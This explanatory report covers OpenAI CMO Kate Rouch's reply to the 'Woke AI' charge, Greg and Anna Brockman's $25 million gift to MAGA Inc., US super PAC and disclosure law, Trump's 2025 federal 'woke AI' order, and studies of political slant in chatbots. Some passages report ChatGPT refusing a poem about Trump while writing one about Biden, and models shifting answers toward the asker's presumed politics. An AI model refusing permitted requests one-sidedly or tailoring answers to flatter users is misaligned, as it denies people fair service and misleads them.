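# OpenAI's marketing chief, the "Woke AI" accusation and Greg Brockman's $25 million pro-Trump donation

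## The people involved and how super PAC money works

In January 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, hired Ann O'Leary, a former aide to the Democrats Gavin Newsom and Hillary Clinton, to run its global policy work. Katie Miller, a conservative podcast host, took the appointment as a sign that the company's leaders were hostile to Donald Trump and called it "Woke AI". Critics use that label for AI systems or companies they accuse of favouring progressive views. Kate Rouch, OpenAI's chief marketing officer, replied on X that not every executive there was an anti-Trump liberal. She pointed to her own Republican background and to the $25 million that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife Anna had recently given to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates but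 may not give them money.

### The people

Rouch became OpenAI's first chief marketing officer in December 2024, after working at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and at Meta. Hinchliffe (2026) counts her among the experienced executives, many of them women, whom OpenAI hired while it was changing from a research organisation into a commercial one. The evidence that she is a Republican is her own reply to Miller, which The Decoder reproduced in *OpenAI CMO responds to "Woke AI" accusations*.

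Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Sam Altman, the chief executive, has been the company's public face in Washington. Brockman had given little to political causes before the autumn of 2025. NOTUS reviewed federal records for *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging* and found that his largest earlier gift was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in September 2016. Anna Brockman had never given on a similar scale before either. Greg Brockman was still near the top of the company ten months after the exchange, when Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’* that OpenAI's incoming chief corporate affairs officer, Jill Hazelbaker, would report to him.

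O'Leary was a leading policy adviser to the Clinton campaign that received Brockman's $2,700. She was later chief of staff to Newsom, the governor of California. At OpenAI, she was vice president of global policy.

Miller is the wife of Stephen Miller, Trump's deputy chief of staff. She worked in the White House until the end of May 2025, advising Elon Musk while he led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office. Mathews (2025), in *Katie Miller—who left Trump’s White House with Elon Musk—surfaces at xAI*, reported that by July she was writing to journalists from an email address at xAI, Musk's AI company, about a permit for its data centre in Memphis. CNN had reported that she left government to work for Musk full-time, though neither of the Millers had spoken about it publicly. These reports link her to xAI in mid-2025 but don't establish whether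 she was still working for the company the following January.

Musk took no part in hiring O'Leary or in the Brockmans' gift, but he has ties to both OpenAI and MAGA Inc. He co-founded OpenAI, later broke with it, built xAI as a competitor, and was suing OpenAI in January 2026. The Post Millennial, a partisan conservative site, notes that he had repeatedly attacked OpenAI as "woke". NOTUS found that he gave MAGA Inc. $5 million on 27 June 2025, a few weeks after his public falling-out with Trump. Miller had therefore worked for the owner of a rival to the company she was criticising, but this doesn't show why she objected to O'Leary. A Trump supporter with no link to Musk might have disliked O'Leary's Democratic past just as much.

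### Gifts with a cap and gifts without one

US law lets a person give a candidate up to $3,500 per election in 2025–26, according to *Contribution limits* from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency to which political committees report their donors and spending. Primary and general elections count separately, so one donor can give a candidate $7,000 across the two, and a married couple can give $14,000. An individual can also give a national party committee up to $44,300 a year for its general account. The Brockmans' gift was more than 7,000 times the $3,500 limit, which did not apply because the money went to a super PAC.

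Super PACs date from 2010. That January, the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. FEC* that companies and unions could spend without limit on elections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*, super PACs then emerged from another case, *SpeechNow v. FEC*, and from decisions by the FEC. The FEC's 2026 training material says a super PAC may accept donations of any size because it agrees to give nothing to candidates. It spends the money mostly on independent expenditures, which Political Law Briefing (2026) defines as payments for messages that expressly call for the victory or defeat of a clearly identified federal candidate.

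News reports often run several kinds of fund together, and the differences matter for reading the January exchange.

| Recipient | Who may give | Cap on one person's gift | What the money does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's campaign | Individuals and ordinary PACs, but not companies | $3,500 per election | Pays for the candidate's own campaign |
| Company PAC | People associated with the company | $5,000 a year | Goes to candidates in capped amounts |
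| Super PAC | Individuals, companies, unions, other PACs | None | Pays for independent advertising and similar activity |
| Inaugural fund | Individuals and companies | None | Pays for the events around a president's swearing-in |

The company PAC, formally called a separate segregated fund, is the easiest kind to misunderstand. The FEC's *Political Action Committees (PACs)* explains that the company sets it up and can pay its running costs, but the political money must come from individuals connected with the company. A company may not give to a candidate from its own treasury, but it may give any amount to a super PAC. American law would therefore allow many companies to give $25 million to MAGA Inc., but OpenAI did not do so.

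An inaugural fund is separate from election spending. The fund for Trump's second inauguration raised a record $245 million, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University that campaigns for tighter rules on political money. Altman gave to that fund. The Associated Press (2024), in *Sam Altman says Trump will ‘lead our country into the age of AI’*, described a planned personal donation of $1 million, but the headline on Fortune's version of the story attributed the donation to OpenAI. It is easy to make the same mistake about Brockman's donation.

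According to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and federally chartered corporations cannot give to super PACs. An individual donor must be a US citizen or hold a green card.

### Independence from the candidate

The missing cap would make the $3,500 limit pointless if a super PAC could simply run a candidate's advertising to order. That is why the law also forbids coordination. An advertisement is coordinated if its sponsor made it in cooperation or consultation with a candidate, the candidate's committee or a party, or at their request. The FEC's *Coordinated communications* sets a test with three parts, and an advertisement has to meet all of them:

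- Payment: someone other than the candidate or the party involved paid for it, in whole or in part.
- Content: it is recognisably about the election. It might urge a vote for or against a named candidate, for example, or name a House candidate in that candidate's district within 90 days of the poll.
- Conduct: the sponsor and the campaign dealt with each other in a way that shaped it. The candidate may have asked for it, agreed to it when the sponsor suggested it, helped to choose its audience or timing, or discussed campaign plans with the sponsor in substance. Information that passes through a shared contractor or a recent campaign employee can count too.

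When an advertisement meets the test, the FEC treats its cost as a contribution to the candidate. Super PACs may not make such contributions, so for them, paying for the advertisement is itself a violation.

The test allows a super PAC to draw on a candidate's speeches, press releases and website, because information from public sources falls outside most of the conduct standards. It concerns how an advertisement came about, so it doesn't cover who has dinner with whom. Public Citizen's *Another Trump-Affiliated List You Should See* (2025), a memo from an advocacy group critical of Trump, counted at least four MAGA Inc. dinners at $1 million a plate in the first months of his second term, and one "Crypto & AI Innovators Dinner" at $1.5 million. Trump hosted and attended all of them at his own properties. "Independent" has a narrow meaning in this area of law. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman,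 OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) calls MAGA Inc. the super PAC arm of Trump's political empire, and the committee could fit that description and still follow every coordination rule.

MAGA Inc. is unusual mainly for raising so much money for a president who cannot run again. It took in $198.9 million between the November 2024 election and the end of June 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Unprecedented Big Money Surge for Super PAC Tied to Trump* (2025). That was more than six times the previous record for a presidential super PAC so early in the cycle, $32.5 million for groups supporting Joe Biden. MAGA Inc. can spend the money on other Republicans, especially in the November 2026 congressional elections. Its first race after the 2024 presidential contest was a special election for a House seat in Tennessee. By November 2025, it had reported spending more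 than $1 million there to support the Republican, Matt Van Epps (Fortune, 2025).

### What a filing shows, and when

Super PACs have to name their donors to the FEC, which publishes the reports. An entry for an individual gives the donor's name, address, employer and occupation, the date and amount of the gift, and the donor's total for the year so far. Naming an employer doesn't mean that the employer gave the money. MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2025), which covers January to June of that year, lists the investor Marc Andreessen as the donor of $3 million, given in two payments, and his venture capital firm, A16Z, only as his employer. The gift was therefore his own and not A16Z's. The same report lists the chip company Advanced Micro Devices itself as the donor of $1 million, with the employer and occupation lines left empty, because that money came from the company.

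Filings list a donor's employer because the law requires a PAC to make its "best efforts" to obtain the occupation and employer of anyone who gives more than $200 in a year. If a donor won't answer, the PAC still complies as long as it can show that it tried, according to the FEC. The employer line identifies the donor and helps reporters and researchers notice when many people from one firm give to the same cause, but it doesn't show whose bank account the money came from.

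The distinction matters legally for companies that do business with the government. A federal contractor may not contribute to a federal candidate, party or committee from the start of contract negotiations until the work is finished, and super PACs may not take its money. But the regulation, published in the eCFR as *Federal Contractors*, expressly allows the contractor's shareholders, officers and employees to give from their personal assets. Llewelyn Engel, a lawyer who advises on these rules, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractors Must Consider What Crosses Pay-to-Play Line* (2026) that this is why people who see the heads of large contractors on donor lists conclude that the contractors are giving, when legally the money comes from individuals.

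A personal donation can count as a company's if the company is paying for it. The FEC's *Contributions in the Name of Another are Strictly Prohibited* (2014) warns that employers who reimburse staff for donations, or pay them bonuses with instructions to donate the money, risk heavy civil penalties, and that those responsible can go to jail. Engel adds that even administrative help from the company can cause problems. A filing alone can't rule this out, because it records the donor's name but not where the money came from. The Congressional Research Service gives the same caution about super PACs generally. In the Brockmans' case, though, none of the three news reports attributes the gift to OpenAI. NOTUS attributes it to the couple, while Schouten (2026), in *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*, and Singh (2026), in *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026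 with $300 million stockpile*, attribute it to Greg Brockman.

MAGA Inc. may formally be a hybrid PAC, although nearly everyone calls it a super PAC. A hybrid PAC keeps one unlimited account for independent spending and a second, capped account for gifts to candidates. In its report for early 2025, MAGA Inc. listed no contributions from individuals. It put the whole $176.9 million under "other federal receipts" and marked each gift "non-contribution", which matches the FEC's term for a hybrid PAC's unlimited account. The difference hardly matters for a donor of $25 million, because money given to either a super PAC or a hybrid PAC's unlimited account cannot go to candidates.

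The Brockmans gave in September 2025, but the public did not find out until the start of January 2026. The rules allow this delay. In a year without a general election, a PAC can report just twice, at the end of July and the end of the following January, so a gift made in early July may stay undisclosed for almost seven months. The Tennessee race seems to have brought this disclosure forward. Under the FEC's *Filing Dates for the Tennessee Special Election in the 7th Congressional District* (2025), a committee that spent money on the race had to file an extra report, covering activity through 22 December and due on 1 January. MAGA Inc.'s filing covers 1 July to 22 December, which is consistent with that requirement. Without that election, the gift could lawfully have stayed private until 31 January, after O'Leary's hiring and Rouch's reply.

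In 2026, an election year, MAGA Inc. moved to monthly reports, and MAGA Inc. (2026) filed its figures for January on 20 February.

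## How "woke AI" became a federal policy charge, 2023 to 2025

The "woke AI" complaint was about three years old when Miller used it against OpenAI. It was originally about ChatGPT's answers, not the people OpenAI hired. In January 2023, two months after the chatbot's release, researchers at the Technical University of Munich reported that its replies to political questionnaires were pro-environmental and left-libertarian. Users also collected examples. Brookings' *The politics of AI* discusses one in which ChatGPT declined to write a poem about Trump but wrote one about Joe Biden.

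Musk was already using the word in December 2022, when he wrote on Twitter that training AI to be woke, which he equated with training it to lie, was deadly. In April 2023 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he would build a "truth-seeking" competitor, and his company xAI released its chatbot Grok that November. His commercial interest is a reason to look for measurements by people without a commercial stake, though it doesn't make his criticism wrong.

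Critics got their best evidence from Google in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniform. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people while engineers worked on a fix. The company explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The absurd pictures were thus an unintended result of a deliberate setting. Most of the later argument is about written answers, which are much harder to trace to such a setting.

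### What the 2025 order covers

Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" on 23 July 2025. That day he said the American people did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). In the order, published by the White House as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, he calls "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that can distort a model's output. His first example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order names no company, but the description fits Gemini.

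Federal agencies may buy only large language models (LLMs, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) whose developers followed two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

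The order applies to government purchases and allows exceptions for national security systems. It does not cover the public version of ChatGPT, and Trump wrote that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market. A vendor that breaks the terms gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the vendor doesn't fix it, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. The order imposes no fines, so the main risk for a company like OpenAI is losing federal business.

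The neutrality principle explicitly bans developers only from intentionally encoding ideological judgments, so a left-leaning test score would not be enough to prove that a developer broke that ban. Trump also told the budget office to let vendors comply by being open about ideological judgments, for instance by disclosing the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model).

### The guidance and its revisions

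The order gave the Office of Management and Budget 120 days to explain how agencies should apply all this. Its director, Russell Vought, took about three weeks longer. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI". He told agencies to ask every LLM vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use;
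- a summary document, or "card", on the model, system or data;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more can ask about training, system prompts, content filters and the vendor's own bias tests. Vought gave paired prompts on political topics as an example of a bias test but set no pass mark. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They also had to put the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, existing ones. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

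The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide contracts, then spent much of 2026 drafting a clause for them. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts. In March, GSA wanted contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance, and it named DEI as a forbidden dogma. In June, it dropped the reference to DEI but required contractors simply to "ensure" compliance, whatever their AI supplier's normal practice. Technology companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir had serious objections to the draft, and the "unbiased AI principles" were among the points in dispute, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

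GSA largely gave way in the final clause, which takes effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" had mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan judgments. A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to make its model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. If GSA ends an order for cause, the contractor's liability for removal costs is capped at 25% of that order's value. The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", using factors it chooses, and can suspend the model at any time. The clause covers products in which an LLM is a material feature, but not tools that a contractor uses only internally, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

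The Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, by contrast, sent buyers templates for enforcing the original principles on 20 October and reminded them that compliance was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). A company selling the same model to both could therefore face two different standards.

### Three ways to measure slant

Neither the order nor the guidance defines neutrality in answers precisely enough to measure it. Researchers have mostly used three methods, each of which measures something different.

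The oldest method is the political questionnaire. A researcher gives a model multiple-choice questions from surveys of people and places its answers on a left-right scale. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave three questionnaires to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All six leaned left on all three. Each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 57–63% of 1,540 questions from Pew, a US polling organisation, and on 75–82% of the 293 most divisive questions.

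A second method has people judge ordinary written answers. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. Without naming the models, they asked 10,007 Americans to compare the answers head to head and rate their slant. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the 30 questions both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, followed by those of Musk's xAI. Models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that raters placed one OpenAI model, o3, on the Democratic side on 27 topics and saw it as neutral on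 the other three.

The study's strength is that raters from both parties agreed, which makes the result hard to dismiss as Republican grievance. Its weakness, which Hall acknowledges, is that what readers perceive as neutral can differ from what is accurate. The team also found that simply instructing the models to be neutral led raters to see less slant and trust the answers more.

OpenAI used the third method, matched prompts, for OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Its staff wrote about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics with five versions each: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged in both directions. A model, GPT-5 thinking, then graded each answer from 0 to 1, with lower scores better, on five faults:

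- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side;
- refusing to answer without good reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. It found little bias on neutral or mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones, with charged liberal prompts reducing objectivity the most. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, a figure that is low partly because most of what people ask ChatGPT has nothing to do with politics. OpenAI used one of the tested models as the grader.

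### Scoring one pair of prompts

OpenAI's sample prompts include a charged liberal question about why the country is funding "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum. In the conservative counterpart, the user begins with "Our country is being invaded" and asks why the military isn't making the borders safer.

If a model answered the liberal user by agreeing that the policy is racist and cruel, the grader would penalize it for amplifying the user's language and for giving an opinion as its own. If it answered the conservative user by putting "invaded" in scare quotes and listing only the humanitarian harms of sending troops, the grader would penalize it for dismissing the user and for one-sided coverage. To score near zero for bias on both answers, the model would have to give the two users the same facts about crossings and deaths, and the same arguments for and against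 tighter enforcement, without taking a side.

OpenAI grades each answer separately, so the overall score measures how far a model is from objectivity, but not which way it leans. A model that flattered liberals and conservatives equally could get the same average as the one in this example. Finding the lean requires comparing the results for liberal and conservative prompts.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, judges the two answers as a pair, which also has problems. For its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the company had GPT-5 re-grade a sample of 250 prompts that Claude had graded. The two graders differed most over Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer was polite but did not do what the user had asked.

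### Why the results disagree

The sharpest disagreement is over a test by The Washington Post. For *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) put the questions from the Dartmouth and Stanford study to six newer models, limited each answer to 30 words, and recorded whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. For example, it argued for abolishing the electoral college and adopting single-payer health care. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings.

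*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay by an outside critic, reran the test on two of the models and reproduced the results. It then removed the test's conditions one after another and showed how much the results depended on them.

| Condition | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
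| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions removed | 15.8% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer new territory for resources. Many Republicans would also say no, so that answer is poor evidence of a left-wing slant. The 30-word limit matters because it forces a model to choose one argument instead of presenting two.

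But the choice it makes under pressure is informative, and the slant remained without the limit. The essay also reports a test of whether answers that presented both sides still preferred one. It found that 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least somewhat left, against 29.5% of Claude's. On a broader rating, only 10.5% of GPT-5.5's answers were solidly left-wing. The fairest reading is that in mid-2026 ChatGPT usually presented conservative arguments but still tended to lean slightly left. That is much milder than the Post's headline figure, but it does not meet OpenAI's stated standard that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction".

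The measured slant also depends on who seems to be asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel added a line identifying the asker as a conservative Republican, the share of answers closer to Democrats' views on 500 divisive questions fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. A line identifying a progressive Democrat moved the share much less, to 85–93%. When the asker was unidentified, the models tended to assume it was a researcher, and on the most partisan questions they predicted 75% of the time that this person wanted the Democratic answer. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the measured slant comes from models fitting their answers to what the presumed questioner wants, but they still regard the left lean under ordinary test conditions as real.

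Models can also show different politics on abstract questions than on practical decisions. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire and found them all left of the parliamentary centre. He then asked leading models to vote in 48 real Swiss referendums, using the official voter booklets, and most agreed most closely with centrist parties. This suggests caution in interpreting questionnaires, but only eight models produced enough votes to analyse, and the political centre in Switzerland differs from that in the US.

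Results differ most for Grok. In the Post's test, it gave only left-leaning arguments 40% of the time, more often than it gave only right-leaning ones. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports on a study by the company Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Grok's biased answers mostly tilted right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tilted left. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one academic evaluation that found Grok left-leaning, like most models, and another that found it the only right-leaning model of eight. The studies used different versions of Grok and different questions, so they may all be right.

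### Do liberal staff make liberal chatbots?

The "woke AI" label combines three claims: that the models' answers are slanted, that their makers are liberal, and that the makers' politics cause the slant. Good evidence supports the first, at least for OpenAI's models, although the size of the slant depends on the test. The second is plausible as an average. The essay that reran the Post's test describes technical staff at the leading laboratories as younger, richer, more educated and more liberal than the US population. Rouch's Republican background and the Brockmans' donation are exceptions to that average, but neither is evidence of how ChatGPT answers a question on the death penalty.

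The third claim is the hardest to establish, because a slant can arise without anyone intending it. A model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. If left-leaning text is more common in that collection, the model becomes more likely to produce it. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) reports that a team led by Ceron sorted English training data with a left-right classifier and found that most of the political content leaned left. This was true of both the initial training data and the material developers later use to turn the model into an assistant.

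In that later stage, companies hire people to score competing answers and then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Raters who like a sympathetic or progressive tone will move the model that way, even if nobody mentions politics and they have never met the company's executives. The research that Barmettler reviews fits this account. One study found that models start near the centre and move left when developers train them to follow instructions. Another, by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at Stanford, compared models' answers with US opinion polls and found that training on human ratings shifted models towards the opinions of liberal, higher-income people. Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models* describes the team's comparison tool.

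Training for accuracy may have a similar effect. The essay on the Post's test cites a 2024 study in which scoring systems trained only to favour truthful answers still developed a modest left lean. Its author suggests that expert consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines now sounds liberal in American politics. If so, the two principles in Trump's order can conflict, because a developer who pursues truthfulness may do worse on a test of ideological neutrality.

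Comparisons between companies also count against a simple link between staff politics and a model's slant. DeepSeek's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers to the Post. Gab, a right-wing social network, advertises its model Arya as built on "conservative principles", but Arya made left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Barmettler found no relation between a model's country of origin and its position on the Swiss questionnaire. However, The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from the same data as its competitors, or even from their output. Any slant that one company's staff introduced could spread to other companies' models that way.

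Makers do have some influence over their models' political leanings. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) placed every tested model on the Democratic side of a scale built from US voters' survey answers, but Grok was the most conservative on average, and models from non-profit organisations leaned further towards Democrats. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* tested seven chatbots and found only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. In the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, in line with Musk's public views. The Decoder sees this as a sign of deliberate intervention.

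Staff could influence a model less visibly through their idea of a neutral answer when they write instructions or check results. According to the essay, such blind spots play a real but weak and mostly unintended part. To test this, researchers would have to compare models built with the same data and training method by teams with different politics, and none of these studies did so.

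## The Brockmans' $25 million gift to MAGA Inc., September 2025 to January 2026

Greg and Anna Brockman gave MAGA Inc. $12.5 million each on the same day in September 2025, according to contribution filings cited in Lubin's *Trump's biggest donors in 2025 were AI CEOs, a TikTok board member* (2026). Briefly's *OpenAI exec becomes top Trump donor with $25 million gift*, which quotes a news report on the disclosure, dates the money's arrival to 12 September. The public found out on 1 January 2026, when MAGA Inc. filed a report with the FEC.

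The $25 million came as two gifts of $12.5 million, one from each of the Brockmans, and the records list them as separate donors. Splitting the sum did not let them give more, because gifts to MAGA Inc. have no cap. Early reports, including those by Bloomberg Government and Singh, credited the whole sum to Greg Brockman.

### Why the gift came out on New Year's Day

MAGA Inc.'s report closed on 22 December because of the special election in Tennessee. It began on 1 July because the previous report had closed on 30 June, and under the FEC's *Tennessee Special Election* calendar, a reporting period always begins the day after the last report closed. The report was due on Thursday 1 January, since the FEC doesn't extend deadlines that fall on federal holidays. Most news outlets covered it on the Friday, which is probably why Singh gives Friday as the filing date.

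The same calendar includes a report due on 20 November, covering activity up to 12 November, that would have disclosed the Brockmans' gift sooner. MAGA Inc. evidently did not file it, because its next report starts on 1 July rather than 13 November. A PAC owes the November report only if it has spent money on the race by the closing date, so the missing report is not a sign of concealment. MAGA Inc. probably entered the Tennessee contest after that date.

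### Mistakes in print

Lake (2026), in *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman gave $5.5 million to protect the home*, wrote that Greg and Anna Brockman each gave MAGA Inc. $25 million, and credited the figure to the Brennan Center. But the Brennan Center wrote in *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026) that the couple gave $25 million "together", half Lake's total. The error may have come from the $50 million that NOTUS reported the Brockmans gave in the autumn of 2025, half of which went to Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC.

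Lake also cited the technology news site The Information for a figure of roughly $75 million in gifts to "Trump-aligned super PACs". But The Information's profile of the couple, *How Greg and Anna Brockman Became MAGA Megadonors* (January 2026), describes Leading the Future as bipartisan. Only the $25 million for MAGA Inc. went to a committee that exists to support Trump.

Lubin called Greg Brockman OpenAI's chief executive, but Altman holds that post. Readers who believed Brockman ran the company would be more likely to think his donation reflected its position.

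The filings name two people as the donors, though some accounts attribute the money to OpenAI. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, which Lake dates to 1 June 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had not donated to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded PAC. It added that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI".

Other accounts date the gift to January 2026, when it became public. But MAGA Inc. received the money more than three months before OpenAI hired O'Leary, so the Brockmans cannot have given it to answer Miller's criticism or to make up for the appointment.

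### How large the gift was

MAGA Inc. started 2025 with $23.8 million in cash, according to its report for the first half of the year. It raised $176.9 million in those six months and about $102 million between 1 July and 22 December. NOTUS puts the year's total at more than $289 million, which leaves about $10 million for the last nine days of December.

That late money also explains why news reports differ on how much cash the committee had. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* put it at $294 million, while Schouten (2026), in *Trump’s super PAC builds $300 million cash stockpile, fueling unrivaled fundraising pace*, put it at more than $304 million. The lower figure fits the filing that closed on 22 December, and the higher one the end of the year.

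The Brockmans' share of MAGA Inc.'s fundraising, and their rank among its donors, depend on the period.

| Period | MAGA Inc. raised | The Brockmans' share | Their rank as a couple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July to 22 December 2025 | About $102 million | 24.5% | First |
| All of 2025 | About $289 million | 8.7% | Behind Crypto.com's operator |
| November 2024 election to the end of 2025 | $305 million | 8.2% | Behind Crypto.com's operator, level with Energy Transfer and its chief executive |

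The first row, which made headlines, covers the second half of MAGA Inc.'s year, when the committee raised a little over half of what it had raised between January and June. Without the Brockmans, the total for the period would have been about $77 million.

The next-largest donors in the same filing were Foris Dax, which operates the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, with $20 million, and the private equity investor Konstantin Sokolov, with $11 million. Together with the Brockmans they gave $56 million, or 55% of the total, so Bloomberg Government's "more than half" is right and Singh's "nearly half" is slightly too low. Among the smaller donors, Stephen Schwarzman, the head of the investment firm Blackstone, gave $5 million in December, as Schouten reported. NOTUS found gifts of the same size from the nursing home owner Ben Landa and the venture capitalist Asha Jadeja.

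Over 2025 as a whole, Foris Dax gave MAGA Inc. more than the Brockmans did. It gave $30 million in total. NOTUS dates all of it to after Trump took office in January 2025, and the Brennan Center had counted it by early February 2026, so practically all of it was given in 2025. *AI Villains and The Trump Admin* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, called the Brockmans MAGA Inc.'s largest donors of 2025, which is incorrect if companies count as donors.

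A narrower version of the claim may hold up, because the Brockmans gave the most of any household that the Brennan Center names. Foris Dax is a company, and the $25 million that the center lists for the pipeline company Energy Transfer and its chief executive, Kelcy Warren, combines corporate and personal money. If the Brockmans are counted separately, though, each gave less than the investor Jeffrey Yass, who gave $16 million. Separate counting would also put Foris Dax first in the second-half filing, with the two Brockmans tied behind it.

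These rankings cover only donors whose names are public. The Brennan Center found that Securing American Greatness, a group that supported Trump's 2024 campaign and doesn't disclose its donors, gave more than $21 million to MAGA Inc. in 2025. That is almost as much as the Brockmans gave, and nobody outside the group can tell how many people the money came from.

Very large gifts were normal for MAGA Inc. The Brennan Center calculated that donors of at least $1 million supplied 96% of what the committee raised after the 2024 election, and donors of at least $5 million supplied 62%. Fox News counted 25 donations of $1 million or more in the second half of 2025. The Brockmans' gift was still much larger than those of other well-known technology executives. Marc Andreessen had given $3 million earlier in the year, and Lubin lists $1 million from Alexander Karp, the chief executive of the data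 analysis company Palantir, in December 2024. The gift also looks large compared with other Republican fundraising. The Congressional Leadership Fund, the super PAC aligned with the party's House leaders, raised about $71.3 million over the period that NOTUS examined, less than three times the Brockmans' gift.

### What the couple had given before

Before September 2025, Greg Brockman's only known political donations were small gifts to one Democrat and one Republican. He gave $2,700 to Hillary Clinton in September 2016. Lubin, citing an NBC News analysis of FEC records, reports a gift of about the same size in 2018 to Patrick McHenry, then a Republican congressman from North Carolina. The Revolving Door Project puts that gift at $2,700 and says it went to McHenry's re-election campaign. In both years, $2,700 was the legal limit on one person's gift to a candidate for a single election. Brockman's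 half of the MAGA Inc. donation was about 4,600 times as large as either gift.

Some accounts put his donation to Clinton at $5,400, but $2,700 has better support. NOTUS and NBC News each checked the FEC's records and found that his largest donation before 2025 was $2,700. He could legally have given Clinton $5,400 through two maximum gifts, one for the primary and one for the general election, but neither analysis describes a second payment to her. His gifts to Clinton and McHenry add up to exactly $5,400, so the higher figure may be his total for both candidates, mistaken for the amount he gave Clinton.

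It is hard to infer Greg Brockman's party from his earlier donations. He gave the same amount to a Democratic presidential candidate and a Republican congressman two years apart, which could mean that he was a moderate or just that he liked both candidates. The size of the 2025 gift would also have been hard to predict from anything he had done before.

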